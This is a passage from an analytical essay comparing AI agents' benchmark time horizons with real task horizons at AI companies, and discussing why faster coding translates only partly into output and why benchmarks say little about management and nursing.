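Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses such company data to compare benchmark and real horizons at 80% success. The benchmark horizon was 41 times as long as the real one at Google (roughly six hours versus nine minutes) and 33 times as long at OpenAI (roughly nine hours versus 16 minutes). Google's figure comes from a single chart, which the company published with its Gemini Argon model.

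Part of the difference comes from using an 80% success rate. At 50%, GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, 17 times the 2.4 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures for its internal tasks. Moving from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon about eightfold on OpenAI's tasks but only four- or fivefold on METR's, which widens the gap from about 17 times to about 30. Naam is therefore right about which horizon is longer at both success rates, but his headline ratio uses the 80% rate, where the data are weakest.

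One objection is that researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. They may give it the long tasks that look most suitable and do the awkward ones themselves. This would raise the success rate on long tasks, flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon without any change in the agent's reliability. The selection can also shift over time. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If difficult tasks go from a fifth of its work to half because researchers have come to trust it, its overall success rate falls from 52% to 40%, even though the agent is no worse. OpenAI warns of such changes, although Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that part of the reported gain may not come from better models.

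Another objection is that the human times may overstate how long an expert would need. METR's participants were new to the code they worked on, and the code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast on a few small issues. Naam accepts that a benchmark's human time may be up to ten times an expert's, but considers the discrepancy too large for this explanation alone. He would still be right after dividing his ratios by ten, though the remaining gap would be only three to four times.

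But a tenfold correction may be too large for long tasks. In METR's examples, newcomers needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes whatever the size of the issue. If the same applied at OpenAI, a 16-minute task would take a newcomer about 80 to 110 minutes, and Naam's ratio for the company would fall from 33 to between five and seven. A 2.4-hour task would take a newcomer three and a half to four hours, and the gap at the 50% level would fall only from 17 times to between 10 and 12 times. Unfamiliarity would then explain most of the gap on short tasks but much less of it on long ones. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's classifier estimated the time of an expert in that code or of a typical programmer, in which case no correction is needed.

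Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon close even a large gap, since a factor of 100 is only seven doublings. How soon depends on which horizon one extrapolates. OpenAI's 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, and at that rate it would reach the present benchmark figure of 40 hours in under two years. The 80% horizon doubled every 19 months, so it would need nearly eight years to grow 33-fold. Both projections use the same four success rates, and neither deserves much confidence.

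In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index. Hanania prefers market indicators. These reflect work that someone was willing to pay for, but they can lag behind what a model can do, since companies need time to find a use and reorganise around it.

Records like OpenAI's are the best evidence of how well AI does a particular job, because they contain the real tasks, tools and colleagues. But they apply to only one kind of employer. OpenAI's researchers know unusually well what agents can do, and their work is mostly code. For other occupations, the closest substitutes are tests made from paid work in that occupation. For programming, METR's software suite is the next best evidence. Contests are the weakest evidence for nearly everything except mathematics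 and programming problems that are already well defined.

### From completed tasks to changed jobs

Automation can begin well before a model is reliable if a person checks its work. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, reviewing the agent's attempt takes r hours, and the person does the whole task by hand if the attempt failed. The expected time is r + (1 − p)T, where p is the agent's chance of success, so using the agent saves time on average whenever p is greater than r/T. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate has nothing to do with reliable performance, and he is right about work that nobody checks.

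Delegating a four-hour task that takes 20 minutes to review saves time if the agent succeeds more than about 8% of the time, while a ten-minute task that takes five minutes to review requires a success rate above 50%. Agents that fail at most long tasks can therefore still be worth having, although this calculation ignores the agent's price and assumes that reviewers catch every failure. At OpenAI, the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October, at list prices. In a small internal survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model.

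Saving time on tasks may not lead to a proportional increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), as described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same programmers, their releases per unit of coding activity would have fallen by more than half.

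Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, gives one interpretation. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / (1 − s + s/k) times as fast. A rise of 180% means k is 2.8, and a 30% rise in releases means the whole became 1.3 times as fast, so s is about 0.36. This is the result one would expect if coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release and AI had sped up nothing else. Even instant coding would then increase releases by only about 56%.

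Another possible explanation is that AI produces longer code for the same function, so that activity overstates the useful work. Teams may also be putting more into each release, or may need more time to get the extra code to users. Rejected work could contribute too, since maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests in METR's study. Each of these would weaken the link between a model's benchmark score and the output of the people who use it, and even a perfect forecast of software horizons would not have been enough to predict the 30% figure.

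Anthropic's own experience fits the same pattern. METR reviewed the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR regarded the employees' answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

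If the employees' estimate were accurate, Amdahl's law would imply that a little over half of the work was accelerated. METR also cautioned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

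As AI takes over some tasks, people spend more of their time on the rest. OpenAI expects this to happen in its own research, with the least automatable tasks becoming the main bottleneck, along with computing power. The timing of job automation may therefore depend most on the tasks AI does worst, and a benchmark that concentrates on what AI does well will miss them.

Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with ability. Ethan Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, gives the example of drug development. AI may find promising compounds much faster, but researchers still have to recruit patients for a clinical trial, give them the drug and wait for the effects, and US regulators require people to review the application. A lack of trust can also hold a company back. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record horizon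 such as Claude Mythos Preview's won't by itself persuade large firms to hand over control.

A long time horizon is closer to a necessary condition for automating long tasks than to a forecast of when companies will automate them. Changes in software releases, hours worked and staffing are better evidence about timing, but they appear only after the change has begun. A forecaster could use agentic tests to estimate when a task becomes feasible, and earlier deployments to estimate the delay before jobs change. Contest scores add little to either estimate outside mathematics. They may be an early sign that models have become better at reasoning, as they were with o1, but they don't show which jobs will be affected.

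### Management and nursing

Much of a manager's work doesn't consist of defined tasks that a test could include. A manager decides which problems need attention, persuades people who disagree, and changes the plan when circumstances change. Workplace tasks are also often connected, as Lee notes, which makes them hard to test one at a time. Neither AIME nor METR's suite covers this kind of work. GDPval includes several management occupations, but it tests how well models produce managers' documents from a given brief.

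OpenAI's records provide indirect evidence about management. Even in August 2026, high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced. Agents may still plan well, since a decision that directs months of work may take only a few words. But researchers attributed the main ideas behind recent models mostly to people. Infobae reports that those who worked on the later training stages and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, while some who worked on initial training had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

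These tests also can't show whether nursing will be automated, because they leave out the work done in person. GDPval includes registered nurses, and one of its sample tasks is to write a consultation report from photographs of a skin lesion. A nurse seeing the patient may also have to clean the wound, notice that the patient is confused, reassure a relative and call a doctor. A perfect score on the report would show only that a model can do the paperwork. If paperwork took 30% of a nurse's shift, automating all of it would free at most 30% of the nurse's time, and the ward would still need someone at the bedside.

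R&D World reports that in one review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. A high score on such questions is evidence of medical knowledge, which nurses and doctors need. But a hospital deciding how many nurses to schedule would learn more from a trial on its own wards that compared nurses' hours, errors and patients' recovery with and without the AI system.
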